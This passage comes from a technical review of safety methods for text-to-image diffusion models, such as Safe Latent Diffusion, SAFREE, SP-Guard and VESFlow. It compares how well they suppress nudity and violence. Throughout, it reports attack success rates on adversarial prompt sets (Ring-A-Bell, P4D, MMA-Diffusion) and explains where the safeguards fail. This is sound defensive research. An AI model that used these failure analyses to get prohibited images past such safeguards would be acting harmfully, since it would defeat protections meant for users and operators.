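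This is good evidence that a high prohibited share doesn't alone make steering fail. Nudity was frequent in the images but not central to the prompt. The prompt "japanese body" and the list of unsafe terms both lead to nude pictures, but they mean different things, so p and u still differ. After SLD subtracts the part they share, the remainder can still produce a clothed Japanese person, which answers the prompt.

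The bias remained with SLD. Countries with the most nudity before SLD tended to have the most afterwards, with a rank correlation of 0.52 (0 means no relation and 1 means an identical order), which is unlikely to be chance with 50 countries. A single setting therefore protects some users less well than others, even when their prompts have the same form. Cleaner training data also reduced nudity. Stable Diffusion 2.0, whose developers had filtered much of the sexual material out of its training data, produced nudity in 12 percent of images on this test without SLD and 6 percent with it.

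### When the prohibited content fills the picture

Schramowski and colleagues recommend momentum for concepts that take up a large part of the image, especially those that form during the warm-up, because such images need heavier editing. They also write that strong enough parameters can eliminate inappropriate content, but only by giving up the aim of keeping changes small. For sensitive uses, such as a service for children, they advise also running a checker on the finished image.

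In a 2023 interview, Schramowski and colleagues said that nudity in pictures of Asian women was hard to remove, and that they could avoid it completely only by moving far from the text prompt. CVPR Daily, the conference's newspaper, reported that using negative prompts or adding the word "dressed" to the prompt also changed the picture too much.

Choi and colleagues later ran a harsher test of SLD, using prompts that ask for the prohibited content itself, in this case nudity. On the shortest set of Ring-A-Bell prompts, NudeNet flagged 93 percent of images without a safeguard, 93 percent with SLD at the strong setting and 79 percent at the maximum. Yu and Moon examined individual failures and found that the maximum setting can change a picture greatly and still leave it unsafe. They attribute this to the mask, which at that setting spreads the push over the whole image instead of concentrating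 it on the unsafe part. The cap may also contribute, since a model whose prompt has been cancelled can draw something else, including another prohibited picture.

### Semantic guidance and a test on eleven models

Brack and colleagues tested whether steering by name works beyond Stable Diffusion 1.4. They generated more than 1.5 million images from the I2P prompts with 11 models, using either a negative prompt or semantic guidance (SEGA). SEGA is a general method for editing pictures with extra text prompts. Like SLD, it adds a term to ordinary guidance that moves the picture away from a described concept and is meant to leave the rest unchanged. Brack and colleagues tuned both methods to change pictures about as much as SLD's strong setting does.

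| Model | No safeguard | Negative prompt | SEGA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 38 percent | 16 percent | 12 percent |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 35 percent | 13 percent | 9 percent |
| MultiFusion | 31 percent | 6 percent | 4 percent |
| A Stable Diffusion variant tuned for sexualised images | 51 percent | 29 percent | 17 percent |
| Paella | 55 percent | 40 percent | 27 percent |

The MultiFusion result is surprising because the model uses the same image generator as Stable Diffusion 1.4, but with a more capable text encoder. Brack and colleagues conclude that a model has to understand a description of prohibited content well to avoid generating that content.

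A negative prompt helped least with the two models that produced the most inappropriate content. It removed 58 percent of flagged images for Stable Diffusion 1.4, but 43 percent for the sexualised variant and 27 percent for Paella. SEGA removed more from all three, at 68, 67 and 51 percent respectively. This is consistent with steering getting harder as the share of prohibited content rises, though Paella's different architecture could also explain its results.

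On Stable Diffusion 1.4, the worst of 25 prompts was still expected to produce 69 percent inappropriate images with SEGA and 80 percent with a negative prompt. Brack and colleagues attribute this to outlier prompts that keep producing inappropriate images regardless of the guidance. They don't say whether those prompts ask for prohibited content, but Yu and Moon's results suggest that such requests are a weak point. On Ring-A-Bell prompts, SEGA reduced the share of unsafe images only from 79 to 61 percent.

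### Dynamic Negative Guidance

Koulischer and colleagues' method, Dynamic Negative Guidance, replaces the constant weight with the odds that the current state leads to the unwanted concept. The sampler updates its estimate of that probability at each step. The estimate rises if the prediction for the unwanted concept fits the state just reached better than the ordinary prediction does, and falls if not. A temperature setting scales these updates, a small offset raises the estimate slightly, and upper and lower limits keep the odds from growing too large.

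The method works well where its assumptions hold. Koulischer and colleagues removed one class at a time from models trained on handwritten digits and on small photographs of ten kinds. The method preserved the remaining classes better than SLD or constant negative guidance did, especially when almost no forbidden images were allowed to remain. In those tests, the forbidden class made up only about a tenth of the training images.

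The experiments with Stable Diffusion 2 used five prompts that usually produce an object they don't name, such as an English breakfast with an egg. The method removed the egg and kept more of the original plate. When the unwanted concept was "the view of a skyline" instead, the guidance switched off and left the breakfast unchanged. The objects in all five prompts were incidental, and no classifier checked whether they were gone.

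The text-to-image version has a basic problem when the unwanted concept is central to the user's prompt. Its correction is the estimated odds times (u − p), the unwanted direction measured from the prompt. In this case u and p nearly coincide, so the direction almost vanishes. The running score also fails, because the estimated odds barely move from their starting value when both predictions fit each step equally well. In the exact theory, enormous odds make up for the tiny difference, but the sampler has no evidence that the odds are enormous.

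Choi and colleagues saw limited gains from this version, so they rebuilt it with a different direction, u − n, which doesn't vanish. The odds still stayed too low. Multiplying the guidance by ten did not help, and on P4D, a set of prompts built to elicit nudity, the attack success rate rose from 52 to 64 percent. Raising the temperature from 0.5 to 2 lowered that rate to 13 percent but made harmless pictures worse. At a temperature of 1.5, some were blurred or oversaturated. Clipping the guidance weight repaired those pictures but weakened the safeguard. On another prompt set, MMA-Diffusion, lowering the clipping limit from 100 to 50 raised the attack success rate from 14 to 39 percent.

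### SP-Guard

Yu and Moon observed that no single SLD setting suits all prompts. In one of their examples, the medium setting was enough for one prompt, but another needed the maximum. Their method, SP-Guard, therefore estimates how risky a prompt is and sets the strength accordingly.

During the first ten of fifty steps, the sampler compares the prompt's direction, p − n, with the direction of each unsafe concept, u − n. It uses cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. The average over those steps for the most similar concept becomes the risk score. After that, the sampler pushes away from the unsafe concept with a weight that is the product of three numbers:

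- the risk score, or zero if the score is negative;
- a schedule, which starts at 4 and later drops to 1;
- a mask, which is zero except at the tenth of positions where the unsafe direction is largest, and there lies between 1 and 2 depending on local similarity.

This reverses SLD's odd behaviour. A prompt that asks for the unsafe concept has a similarity near 1, so the weight can reach 8 at the selected positions, whereas SLD's weight without momentum stops at 1. A harmless prompt leads to almost no steering. But the sampler measures for ten steps before it acts, and the mask leaves nine-tenths of the latent untouched at any step, so the method looks better suited to covering part of a figure than to replacing a whole scene.

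Yu and Moon measured the share of unsafe images by averaging the verdicts of four classifiers. On Ring-A-Bell prompts, SP-Guard reduced that share from 79 to 25 percent, while SLD at its maximum setting reduced it to 34 percent. On MMA-Diffusion prompts, SP-Guard reduced it only from 67 to 49 percent, and SLD did better, at 42 percent. SP-Guard kept images closer to the originals than SLD did on both sets. It changed images more on Ring-A-Bell than on I2P, as one would expect of a method that adapts to the prompt.

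### Concept Removal Guidance

Choi and colleagues' own method, Concept Removal Guidance, makes the smallest change to p that keeps the concept's estimated presence within a limit. The core of the estimate is

‖p − n‖² − ‖p − u‖²

where the double bars mean the length of a vector. The score is high when the prompt's prediction is far from the no-prompt prediction and close to the unwanted one. The full estimate weights this quantity as evidence about the finished picture and adds the average from earlier steps.

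If the score is within the limit, τ, the sampler leaves p alone. Otherwise it uses

p − ω · (u − n), with ω = (score − τ) / (k · ‖u − n‖²)

where k is the weight on the current step's evidence. The formula is an exact solution because the limit defines a flat boundary in the space of possible predictions, and the nearest point on a flat boundary lies straight across from where one starts. It has no odds and no division by a quantity such as 1 − r, so a small error in the estimate can't become a huge one in the way it can with Dynamic Negative Guidance.

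The case of p = u shows why this suits central content better. The second term of the score vanishes, so the score is high when the prompt describes the concept. With τ = 0 and no earlier steps, the current score is k/2 times ‖u − n‖², and ω is exactly one half, which puts the prediction midway between the concept and no prompt. This moves the prediction only partway from the concept, but evidence from earlier steps raises ω if the concept persists. Choi and colleagues also multiply ω by a factor above 1, which they found made removal more reliable.

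On prompts built to elicit nudity from Stable Diffusion 1.4, the method cut the attack success rate from 93 to 1 percent on the shortest Ring-A-Bell set, from 85 to 3 percent on P4D, and from 95 to 16 percent on MMA-Diffusion. On Stable Diffusion 3, it cut the P4D rate from 68 to 6 percent. The prohibited share of these prompts is close to 1, so the results show that steering by name can suppress central content much more often than SLD's record suggests.

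Concept Removal Guidance was less effective against violence than against nudity. On three sets of Ring-A-Bell prompts, Q16 flagged 96 to 99 percent of images without a safeguard and still flagged 25 to 30 percent with the method applied. Some of those remaining flags may be Q16's usual false alarms. Violence is also a broader target than nudity, and the negative prompt described it with five terms, "Bleeding, Blood, Gun, Weapon, Wounded". Choi and colleagues acknowledge that the method depends on the operator's choice of words, and that its score measures the presence of the concepts those words describe, not harm. They measured picture quality and prompt fidelity on harmless captions, so those results don't show what a user gets after asking for prohibited content.

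### Conflicts between categories of harm

Operators usually want to prohibit several kinds of content at once, and SLD does this by putting them all in one list. Xiang, Hong and colleagues (2026) show in *When Safety Collides* that combining them this way can badly weaken the safeguard. They ran SLD at its maximum setting on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and varied only the list of unsafe terms.

| Terms in the unsafe list | Harmful images, sexual prompts | Harmful images, violent prompts |
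|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 67.2 percent | 52.8 percent |
| Sexual content only | 3.2 percent | 26.4 percent |
| Violence only | 59.4 percent | 6.2 percent |
| Hate only | 72.4 percent | 34.6 percent |
| Hate and sexual content | 5.8 percent | 20.4 percent |
| All seven categories | 48.8 percent | 13.6 percent |

With a list of words specific to sexual content, SLD removed nearly all the harmful images that the sexual prompts produced, but with its full default list it removed only about a quarter of them. Xiang and colleagues attribute this to each category having its own direction in the latent space. Some of these directions oppose each other, so a combined list produces a compromise in which the relevant direction is weak. The "hate" row suggests that a list for a different category can even increase the number of harmful images, although the rise of five points is small.

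The supplement to *When Safety Collides* repeats the test in other conditions. For sexual prompts, 42.9 percent of the images were still harmful with a list of only the category names, and 25.8 percent were with a list of 42 detailed terms. Stable Diffusion 3 was less affected, with 18.2 percent of images harmful using the full list and 7.8 percent using sexual terms alone.

The choice of words may also explain why earlier results conflict. On Ring-A-Bell prompts, Choi and colleagues found that a plain negative prompt left about 21 percent of images flagged, far fewer than SLD did, while Yu and Moon found that it left 73 percent flagged, far more than SLD did at its maximum. Choi and colleagues' negative prompt listed only terms for nudity, whereas Yu and Moon set out to test several unsafe concepts together. Their prompts and classifiers also differed, so the word list is probably not the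 whole explanation. Operators should still test the exact list they will use, since adding a category can undo existing protection.

Xiang and colleagues' remedy, Conflict-aware Adaptive Safety Guidance, computes a separate direction for each category. At every step, the sampler finds the category whose direction is most similar to the prompt's and applies SLD to that category alone. On T2VSafetyBench, a set of prompts that includes pornography and gore, the share of harmful images fell from 25.2 percent with ordinary SLD to 9.8 percent. When a language model instead chose the category once, at the start, the share was 12.3 percent, but this version did worse than ordinary SLD on another set of prompts. Each category needs its own prediction, so with seven categories an image took 10.3 seconds instead of 4.

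When the prohibited concept is the subject, choosing the category should be easy because the prompt describes it directly. A request that combines two kinds of harm is more difficult, because each step steers the image away from only one category. The image may also depart from the request. Xiang and colleagues acknowledge such shifts in their supplement, especially when the harm is "entangled with the core object", because preserving the prompt's meaning can prevent complete removal. They consider this acceptable when the request is malicious. The same shift would be a failure for a request like the army surgeon's, where the image should show some sign of injury.

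## Removing the concept from the model's reading of the prompt

An operator can alter the prompt's vectors so that the version the denoising network receives should no longer carry the prohibited meaning. Negative guidance, by contrast, leaves the prompt intact and steers generation away from part of it at every step.

### How SAFREE edits a prompt

*SAFREE* (Yoon, Yu and colleagues, 2024; presented at a conference in 2025) describes a method of this kind that needs no training. The operator writes a list of unsafe phrases, such as "Sexual Acts" and "Pornography", and the text encoder turns each one into a vector. All the weighted sums of these vectors form the unsafe subspace. Any vector splits into a part that lies in the subspace, called its projection, and a remainder. The length of the remainder is the vector's distance from the subspace.

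SAFREE then identifies the tokens (words or pieces of words) that bring the prompt close to the subspace. It leaves out one token at a time, averages the vectors of the others and measures how far that average is from the subspace. If the distance rises sharply, the missing token was bringing the prompt closer to the unsafe phrases. SAFREE flags a token when the distance without it is more than 1 percent above the mean of the distances obtained by leaving out each of the other tokens.

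For each flagged token, SAFREE subtracts the projection of the token's vector onto the unsafe subspace. It then projects the result onto the space spanned by the leave-one-out averages, which keeps the new vector within the range of meanings the prompt already had. SAFREE leaves the other tokens' vectors unchanged.

The sampler uses the altered prompt for only some of the steps:

number of steps = 10 × sigmoid(1 − similarity)

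Similarity here is the cosine similarity between the original prompt and its projected version. The sigmoid function turns 0 into 0.5 and 1 into about 0.73, so the formula gives 5 steps when the projection changes nothing, 7 when the two versions are unrelated, and never more than 9. In a run of 50 steps, the original prompt therefore guides at least 40 of them.

The last part of SAFREE works on the latent. During the altered steps, it computes image features under both the original and altered prompts and separates them into frequencies with a Fourier transform. Low frequencies carry the broad layout, style and colour, and SAFREE scales down some of them in the altered version. The paper's text describes reducing those that are weaker than in the original version, but its equation reduces the stronger ones. Anyone installing SAFREE should check which of these the code does.

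On Stable Diffusion 1.4, SAFREE cut the attack success rate from 83 to 11 percent on Ring-A-Bell and from 99 to 38 percent on P4D, but only from 96 to 59 percent on MMA-Diffusion. Projection accounted for most of the reduction, lowering the P4D rate to 42 percent when used alone.

### A worked example

Suppose each token is a vector of two numbers, the first for gore and the second for everything else. The unsafe subspace is then the horizontal axis. A vector's distance from that axis is the absolute value of its second number, and subtracting its projection onto the axis sets its first number to 0. The second projection changes nothing here, because the averages already span the whole plane. The invented vectors below stand for "bloody medieval battle, dawn" and "close-up, gory wound".

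| Token | Vector | Distance when left out | Flagged | New vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| bloody | (1.0, 0.2) | 1.00 | yes | (0, 0.2) |
| medieval | (0, 1.0) | 0.73 | no | (0, 1.0) |
| battle | (0.2, 1.0) | 0.73 | no | (0.2, 1.0) |
| dawn | (0, 1.0) | 0.73 | no | (0, 1.0) |
| close-up | (0.4, 0.5) | 0.15 | no | (0.4, 0.5) |
| gory | (1.0, 0.1) | 0.35 | yes | (0, 0.1) |
| wound | (0.9, 0.2) | 0.30 | yes | (0, 0.2) |

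The average vector of the battle prompt moves from (0.30, 0.80) to (0.05, 0.80). It keeps 94 percent of its length, and almost everything left in it is harmless, so it still guides the network to draw a medieval battle at dawn.

The average for the wound prompt moves from (0.77, 0.27) to (0.13, 0.27) and keeps only 37 percent of its length, which leaves little to draw. A third of what remains still points to gore, because "close-up" has picked up some of that meaning from its neighbours and the test didn't flag it. A real network processes tokens separately instead of averaging them, but it starts from the same weakened token vectors.

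The test also flags a token only if it stands out from the rest of its prompt, so SAFREE removes nothing when the prohibited meaning is spread evenly over all the tokens.

One way round the emptiness is to supply a replacement. Vice, Akhtar and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Without Semantic Disruptions*, pair each category of harm with a safe phrase, such as "full clothing" for sexual content and "a beautiful natural scene" for shocking content. They run a second sampling process from the same noise with the safe phrase as its prompt, and blend the two latents. The original prompt supplies the layout. This makes sense for a figure who needs clothes, but a natural scene blended into a gory close-up is hardly an answer to the request. Their main tests also took each prompt's category from the dataset's labels, so the results leave out the mistakes that a detector would make. (Rewriting the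 prompt in words is another way to replace the subject.)

### Training a classifier on the prompt's vectors

*CGCE* (Nguyen and Patel, 2025) replaces SAFREE's geometric test with a small classifier. A language model writes 1,000 pairs of prompts with similar content, and only one prompt in each pair contains the prohibited concept. The classifier learns from these pairs to estimate the probability that a prompt contains the concept. It also scores each token by how strongly the token relates to a few words that name the concept.

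If the probability is 0.5 or less, the prompt goes through unchanged. Otherwise, CGCE finds the direction in which changing the vectors would raise the probability fastest and moves them the opposite way, adjusting the highest-scoring tokens most. One or two rounds usually bring the probability close to 0.

On Stable Diffusion 1.4, CGCE lowered the attack success rate from 97 to 4 percent on Ring-A-Bell and from 76 to 4 percent on P4D. On UnlearnDiffAtk, 27 percent of images still showed nudity. In the same tests, the attack success rate on Ring-A-Bell was 75 percent with SAFREE, compared with 11 percent in the SAFREE paper, which used a different setup.

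Those prompts ask for nudity, so editing the text can clearly suppress content that is central to a prompt. It is less clear what the user gets instead. The training pairs steer the classifier towards the nearest prompt without the concept, which for nudity usually describes a clothed person. There is no similarly close substitute for a gory wound. Nguyen and Patel did test removing a whole object, a church, and reduced its attack success rate from 98 to 16 percent. But, as with Concept Removal Guidance, picture quality and prompt fidelity were scored only on ordinary captions.

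*SafeGuider* (Qi, Tang and colleagues, 2025) uses a three-layer network to classify a prompt from a single vector. The vector belongs to a marker that the text encoder adds at the end of every prompt, and it gathers meaning from all the words before it. If the network classifies the prompt as unsafe, SafeGuider looks for a version that the network accepts and that stays similar to the original. It does this with a beam search over changes to the tokens, keeping several promising candidates at each stage.

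Depending on the kind of attack, between 0.01 and 5.48 percent of unsafe prompts got past SafeGuider's detection, even when the classifier hadn't seen that kind in training. For the prompts it caught, the search removed 82 to 93 percent of sexually explicit content and 93 to 96 percent of other harmful content. The search's two goals, safety and similarity, conflict when the prohibited content is the subject of the prompt. For example, a version of the wound prompt that passes the classifier can't also be close to the original.

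Unlike SAFREE, both methods require training, although neither changes the image model's weights. CGCE needs new pairs and a short training run for every new concept, and a separate classifier for each text encoder.

### Language-model text encoders

Stable Diffusion 1.4 uses CLIP's text encoder. Newer models such as Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX also use T5, a larger encoder trained on text alone to fill in missing words. T5 spreads meaning across the sentence. In an example from Nguyen and Patel, "woman" takes on some of the meaning of "naked", but SAFREE flags only "naked". Even when they forced SAFREE to project every token, it removed the nudity only partly, for instance by adding some clothing.

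SAFREE is much less effective on T5-based models. On Stable Diffusion 3, it lowered the attack success rate on Ring-A-Bell from 84 to 58 percent, but only to 77 percent without the negative prompt that runs alongside the projection. FLUX has no negative prompt, because its developers trained it to produce guided pictures without the separate no-prompt prediction. On FLUX, the rate fell only from 97 to 88 percent. Choi and Yoon (2026), in *Safe Few-Step Generation via Velocity Editing*, tested a smaller version of FLUX and found that SAFREE left the rate at 65 percent, about where it was without a safeguard, and lowered the CLIP score on harmless captions from 0.260 to 0.245. An operator who moves SAFREE to a T5-based model could therefore reduce image quality and get almost no protection.

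CGCE worked much better. Using a classifier trained on T5's vectors, it cut FLUX's rate on Ring-A-Bell from 97 percent to under 1 percent. The problem therefore seems to be removing a concept word by word, rather than editing T5's vectors itself.

### Joint attention between text and image

In older models with cross-attention, the prompt's vectors stay fixed while the model generates the image. FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3 put text and image tokens into one sequence, and every layer updates both. Editing the prompt at the start gives less control in these newer models because the text and image tokens keep changing each other afterwards. Two methods from one research group act inside the attention layers instead.

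FLUX has more than 1,000 attention heads, parallel units that each compare tokens in their own way. For each head, *SafeRoPE* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) collects the vectors that unsafe subject words produce and extracts the few directions that account for most of them. A token's risk score, from 0 to 1, is the share of its vector's squared length that lies along those directions. Only some heads clearly separate unsafe prompts from safe ones. In those heads, SafeRoPE rotates the risky part of each vector, further when the score is higher, and leaves the rest unchanged.

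SafeRoPE has to learn the rotations, so it isn't training-free. The training objective favors a large change in the predicted velocity for unsafe prompts and a small one for ordinary captions. It doesn't specify what the picture should show instead of the prohibited content, which matters most when that content was the picture's main subject.

On FLUX.1-dev, SafeRoPE reduced the share of images with blood from 68 to 16 percent on prompts about blood. The share with nudity fell from 39 to 15 percent on Unsafe-1K, a set of prompts built to elicit it, and from 10 to 7 percent on sexual prompts from I2P. SafeRoPE's training prompts also came from Unsafe-1K, so the smaller improvement on I2P may better indicate how well it works on unfamiliar prompts. The CLIP score on harmless captions didn't change.

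The group's other method, the Unified Visual Safety Regulator (UVR), needs no training and works on the image tokens. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Unified Safe In-context Image Generation in Multimodal Diffusion Transformers*. They found that in text-to-image generation, the prompt's meaning enters the image mostly in the first three steps, after which the image tokens mainly refine one another. Prohibited content therefore has a location in the image very early in generation.

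To prepare UVR, an operator generates as few as two images of the prohibited thing, marks the relevant areas with a segmentation tool and stores the network's internal vectors for those areas. During sampling, UVR compares each patch of the new image with the stored vectors, groups the matching patches into a region and expands it slightly. Within this region, UVR weakens the prompt's influence, strengthens that of the surrounding safe patches and, in the early steps, mixes in random noise.

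| Prohibited content | No safeguard | UVR | UVR with noise at every step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity | 43 percent | 9 percent | 1 percent |
| Blood | 68 percent | 33 percent | 8 percent |
| Pikachu | 100 percent | 28 percent | 19 percent |
| Weapons | 72 percent | 40 percent | 35 percent |

The figures are for FLUX.1-dev. Adding noise at every step suppresses the target concept more, but the standard version stops adding noise early to protect the rest of the picture. When the target was weapons, for example, adding noise at every step lowered the CLIP score on harmless captions from 30.9 to 30.0.

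UVR fills the prohibited region using the safe patches around it, so it should work best when there are plenty of them. It can draw on the rest of a soldier's sleeve to replace a bloodstain, but a wound that fills the frame leaves it little to use. Yang and colleagues don't report results by the size of the region. They warn that UVR suits content that is impermissible in any context, and that medical, educational or journalistic pictures need a moderator who can take the context into account, which would make UVR the wrong tool for the army surgeon.

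### Few sampling steps

Models that generate an image in four or eight steps allow few corrections, and making each correction larger can spoil the image. Even a method that adjusts the prompt's vectors based on the partly formed image had no effect on nudity in an eight-step version of FLUX.

Choi and Yoon's method, VESFlow, leaves the prompt alone and changes the velocity. Its target is the velocity the model would predict if only safe finished images were possible, which is the flow-matching counterpart of the safe denoiser. By Bayes' rule, and with one approximation, this gives

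new velocity = v + λ · [t / (1 − t)] · ∇g / (1 − g)

Here g is an image classifier's probability that the clean-image estimate is unsafe, ∇g is the direction in which g rises fastest, and λ sets the strength. The sampler moves against the velocity, so adding ∇g to it makes the picture safer.

If the classifier ends in a sigmoid function, ∇g contains a factor of 1 − g that cancels the 1 − g term in the correction. The correction therefore doesn't grow without limit as g approaches 1, whereas the similar term 1 − r in the safe-denoiser theorem magnifies errors. VESFlow does have to cap the factor t/(1 − t), which becomes infinite at the first step, where t = 1. Skipping that step instead raised the attack success rate on the eight-step model from 27 to 58 percent.

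VESFlow's weaker point is its approximation, which applies the classifier to the average of the possible images, although the theory requires averaging the classifier's results for each image. Choi and Yoon acknowledge that the two can differ and that the method may become unstable for prompts with almost no safe outputs. For those prompts, they suggest first using a text-side method to subtract the concept from the prompt. The combination lowered the rate on Ring-A-Bell from 27 to 23 percent.

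| Test prompts | Eight steps, no safeguard | Eight steps, VESFlow | Four steps, no safeguard | Four steps, VESFlow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ring-A-Bell, nudity | 65 percent | 27 percent | 71 percent | 15 percent |
| MMA-Diffusion, nudity | 67 percent | 5 percent | 42 percent | 8 percent |
| Ring-A-Bell, violence | 82 percent | 43 percent | 81 percent | 50 percent |

The method's project page, *VESFlow* (Choi and Yoon, 2026), adds a stronger variant that also pushes away from the unsafe velocity. This variant reached 6 percent on Ring-A-Bell nudity prompts with four steps.

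VESFlow needs no training, but it depends on a classifier for each kind of content. Choi and Yoon used an existing one for nudity and had to train their own for violence. To check how much of the request survived, they compared pictures from nudity prompts with cleaned-up versions of those prompts. VESFlow's pictures matched almost as well as unprotected ones, with CLIP scores of 0.205 and 0.209. A rival method that steers towards the word "peaceful" fared worse on a prompt for a man with a gun on the subway. At a weak setting, it turned the gun into something like a branch, and at a strong one it produced an unrelated outdoor scene.

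### Cost and harmless prompts

The usual argument for working on the text is that it takes little compute and spares harmless prompts. This is largely true of CGCE and SafeGuider, which edit the vectors once, before sampling, and only if a classifier flags the prompt. But CGCE's classifier also flags 7 percent of ordinary captions with CLIP's vectors and 11 percent with T5's, so a T5-based service would unnecessarily edit about one harmless prompt in nine. The damage appears to be slight, since the CLIP score on Stable Diffusion 1.4 fell only from 31.3 to 31.0.

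The argument is weaker for SAFREE. In Yoon and colleagues' timing test, SAFREE took 9.85 seconds per image, about the same as Safe Latent Diffusion, while models with edited weights took as little as 5.94 seconds. SAFREE also has no absolute threshold, and some token will usually stand out even in a harmless prompt. When Yoon and colleagues used it to remove Van Gogh's style, GPT-4o recognised the styles of other artists in 85 percent of images, down from 95 percent.

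An initial check spares harmless prompts, and an operator can put one in front of an image-side method too. VESFlow takes 2.16 seconds per image, compared with 0.95 for the unprotected eight-step model. Quickly comparing the prompt with a list of unsafe words first cuts the time for harmless prompts to 0.96 seconds. UVR adds about six seconds to a 19-second image when it finds something and two when it doesn't. However, anything the check misses gets no protection. When Choi and Yoon raised the similarity threshold from 0.3 to 0.5, the attack success rate on Ring-A-Bell rose from 27 to 54 percent.

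Text-side methods also depend on the prohibited content coming from the prompt's wording. For example, a safeguard that checks for unsafe words finds little in the "country body" prompts.

Image editing has the same gap. A user can upload a picture that contains nudity and ask only for a necklace, so the text doesn't mention the nudity. Yang and colleagues tested this with 449 unsafe pictures and harmless editing instructions. Without a safeguard, the editing model FLUX.1-Kontext returned 402 unsafe results. Three methods that edit the model's weights or its text vectors reduced that to between 390 and 397. UVR, which uses the image, reduced it to 151.

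## Steering by example images and by watching the picture form

Some prohibited content is hard to define in words. An operator can instead give the sampler example images to avoid, or inspect the partly formed image and correct it when it starts to look prohibited. Both approaches depend on the image's content, so they can catch content that the prompt never mentions.

### The Safe Denoiser in practice

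The safe-denoiser theorem gives an exact correction, [r/(1 − r)] · (D − U), but the unsafe denoiser U and the odds are both unknown in practice. Kim and colleagues estimate them from a *negation set*, a set of example images that the sampler steers away from. They used 515 images for nudity, all generated by Stable Diffusion 1.4 from I2P prompts and scored above 0.6 by NudeNet. They used 3,000 images to cover seven kinds of harm together.

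At each step where the method is active, the sampler does four things:

1. It measures the similarity between the current noisy state and every example, using a bell curve that falls towards zero with distance.
2. It averages the examples, giving the most similar ones the most weight. The result is Û, its estimate of the unsafe denoiser.
3. It averages the similarities themselves and multiplies the result by a tuned constant, η. This replaces the odds.
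4. It adds that weight times (D − Û) to the data denoiser.

If two examples have similarities of 0.3 and 0.1, Û is three parts the first picture and one part the second. Their average similarity is 0.2, so η = 0.33 gives a weight of 0.066.

The theorem promises the ideal output, and each shortcut gives up part of that promise.

- **Examples instead of all prohibited images.** A prohibited picture that resembles none of the examples gets almost no correction, so its probability is no longer zero. The attack success rate kept falling as Kim and colleagues enlarged the set from 200 images to about 500.
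- **A hand-set bell curve.** In the theorem, the noise level determines how wide the curve is. The text-to-image version uses a fixed width, 1.0 or 3.15 depending on the text-based safeguard beside it, so tuning decides which examples count as close.
- **A constant instead of the denominator.** The correction no longer has the right size, so it can leave prohibited pictures in or remove safe ones that resemble them.
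- **Early steps only.** The text-to-image version acts at noise levels 780 to 1,000, roughly the first 11 of 50 steps, and only when the similarity exceeds a threshold. Anything that becomes prohibited later goes uncorrected. Kim and colleagues stop early because Û is a blend of stored pictures, and pushing away from a blend spoils fine detail.

The last shortcut should matter less for central content than for small details. A wound that fills the frame takes shape early, while a banned emblem on a coin may not appear until the correction has ended.

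With 515 examples, the method adds only 0.02 seconds to the 3.18 seconds it takes to generate an image. It also works in cases where describing the unwanted content in words does not. For example, four versions of *The Scream* were enough to remove Munch's style from the Barbie pictures.

How much it adds to a text-based safeguard is less certain. Kim and colleagues found that adding it to SAFREE lowered the attack success rate on MMA-Diffusion from 60 to 47 percent. But Kil, Nam and colleagues tested the same combination with a different judge in *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2026) and found almost no benefit. The share of acceptable images rose by three points on one nudity set, stayed the same on another, and fell by about two points on MMA-Diffusion and Ring-A-Bell.

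### Two tests where the negated class dominates

Kim and colleagues also tested the method without any text-based safeguard, on two models that take no written prompt. In both tests, most of the images generated without the method belonged to the class the researchers were trying to remove.

| Test | No safeguard | Safe Denoiser | Sparse repellency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chihuahua requests that gave a recognisable Chihuahua | 68 percent | 0 | 0 |
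| Requests for 999 other classes that gave the right thing | 76 percent | 14 percent | 1 percent |
| Precision, ImageNet model | 0.72 | 0.62 | 0.59 |
| Recall, ImageNet model | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.54 |
| Women among generated faces | 64.0 percent | 55.6 percent | 53.1 percent |
| FID of generated faces against photographs of men | 109.1 | 96.6 | 130.5 |

Kim and colleagues used a separate classifier to pull the ImageNet model, which can draw any of 1,000 classes, strongly towards the class they requested. Requesting a Chihuahua while negating Chihuahuas therefore tested the method against a direct request for prohibited content. The share of images with a recognisable Chihuahua fell from 68 percent to zero, though with only 50 images the true rate could still be as high as about 6 percent. Precision, the share of generated images that look like real ones, fell from 0.72 to 0.62.

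The result in the second row of the table is much worse. With Chihuahuas negated, only 14 percent of requests for anything else gave a recognisable result, down from 76 percent. Kim and colleagues present this as a success because the figure for sparse repellency was 1 percent, but no service could accept it. Part of the effect on Chihuahuas was specific to them. If their recognition rate had fallen only in the same proportion as that of the other classes, about 12 percent of the Chihuahua images would still have been recognisable, and the chance of seeing none in 50 would be about 1 in 800.

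The face model generates faces at random, and without a safeguard 64.0 percent of them were women. Using 1,000 photographs of women as negative examples reduced that to 55.6 percent. An exact safe denoiser would have reduced it to zero.

The scoring explains some of the difference between the two tests. A Chihuahua counted as removed if the classifier gave the image any other label, whether it showed another breed or was garbled. The face classifier had only two labels, so it had to classify even an ambiguous or damaged face as a man or a woman.

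Similarity is also a poor way to tell whether a portrait shows a man or a woman. Pose, lighting and background account for much of the distance between two photographs, so a photograph of a man may be closer to many of the example photographs of women than a photograph of another woman is. The average of a thousand women's faces looks much like the average of all faces, so little in D − Û is specific to women.

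The size of the class probably also matters. Chihuahua is one of about a thousand ImageNet classes, so the model can draw many other things. Women made up most of the face model's output, and the exact weight at the start of sampling would have been 64/36, or about 1.8, but Kim and colleagues used a constant of 0.05 multiplied by a similarity.

The set-ups also differed. The correction ran at noise levels 200 to 800 for ImageNet but at every level for faces, and the example faces came from a different dataset than the model's training data. No experiment separates these explanations, so neither result can reliably predict what would happen with a request such as the gory wound.

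### Sparse repellency

Sparse repellency, a method that Kirchhof and colleagues published in 2024, surrounds each example image with a ball of fixed radius R. While the clean-image estimate is outside every ball, the sampler leaves it alone. If the estimate comes within a distance d of an example, and d is less than R, the sampler adds

(R/d − 1) · (D − example)

With a single example, this rule moves the estimate straight out to the surface of the ball. For instance, with R = 10 and d = 4, the correction is 1.5 times the current gap, which increases the distance from 4 to 10. The rule doesn't require the odds, but it also has no link to the ideal output.

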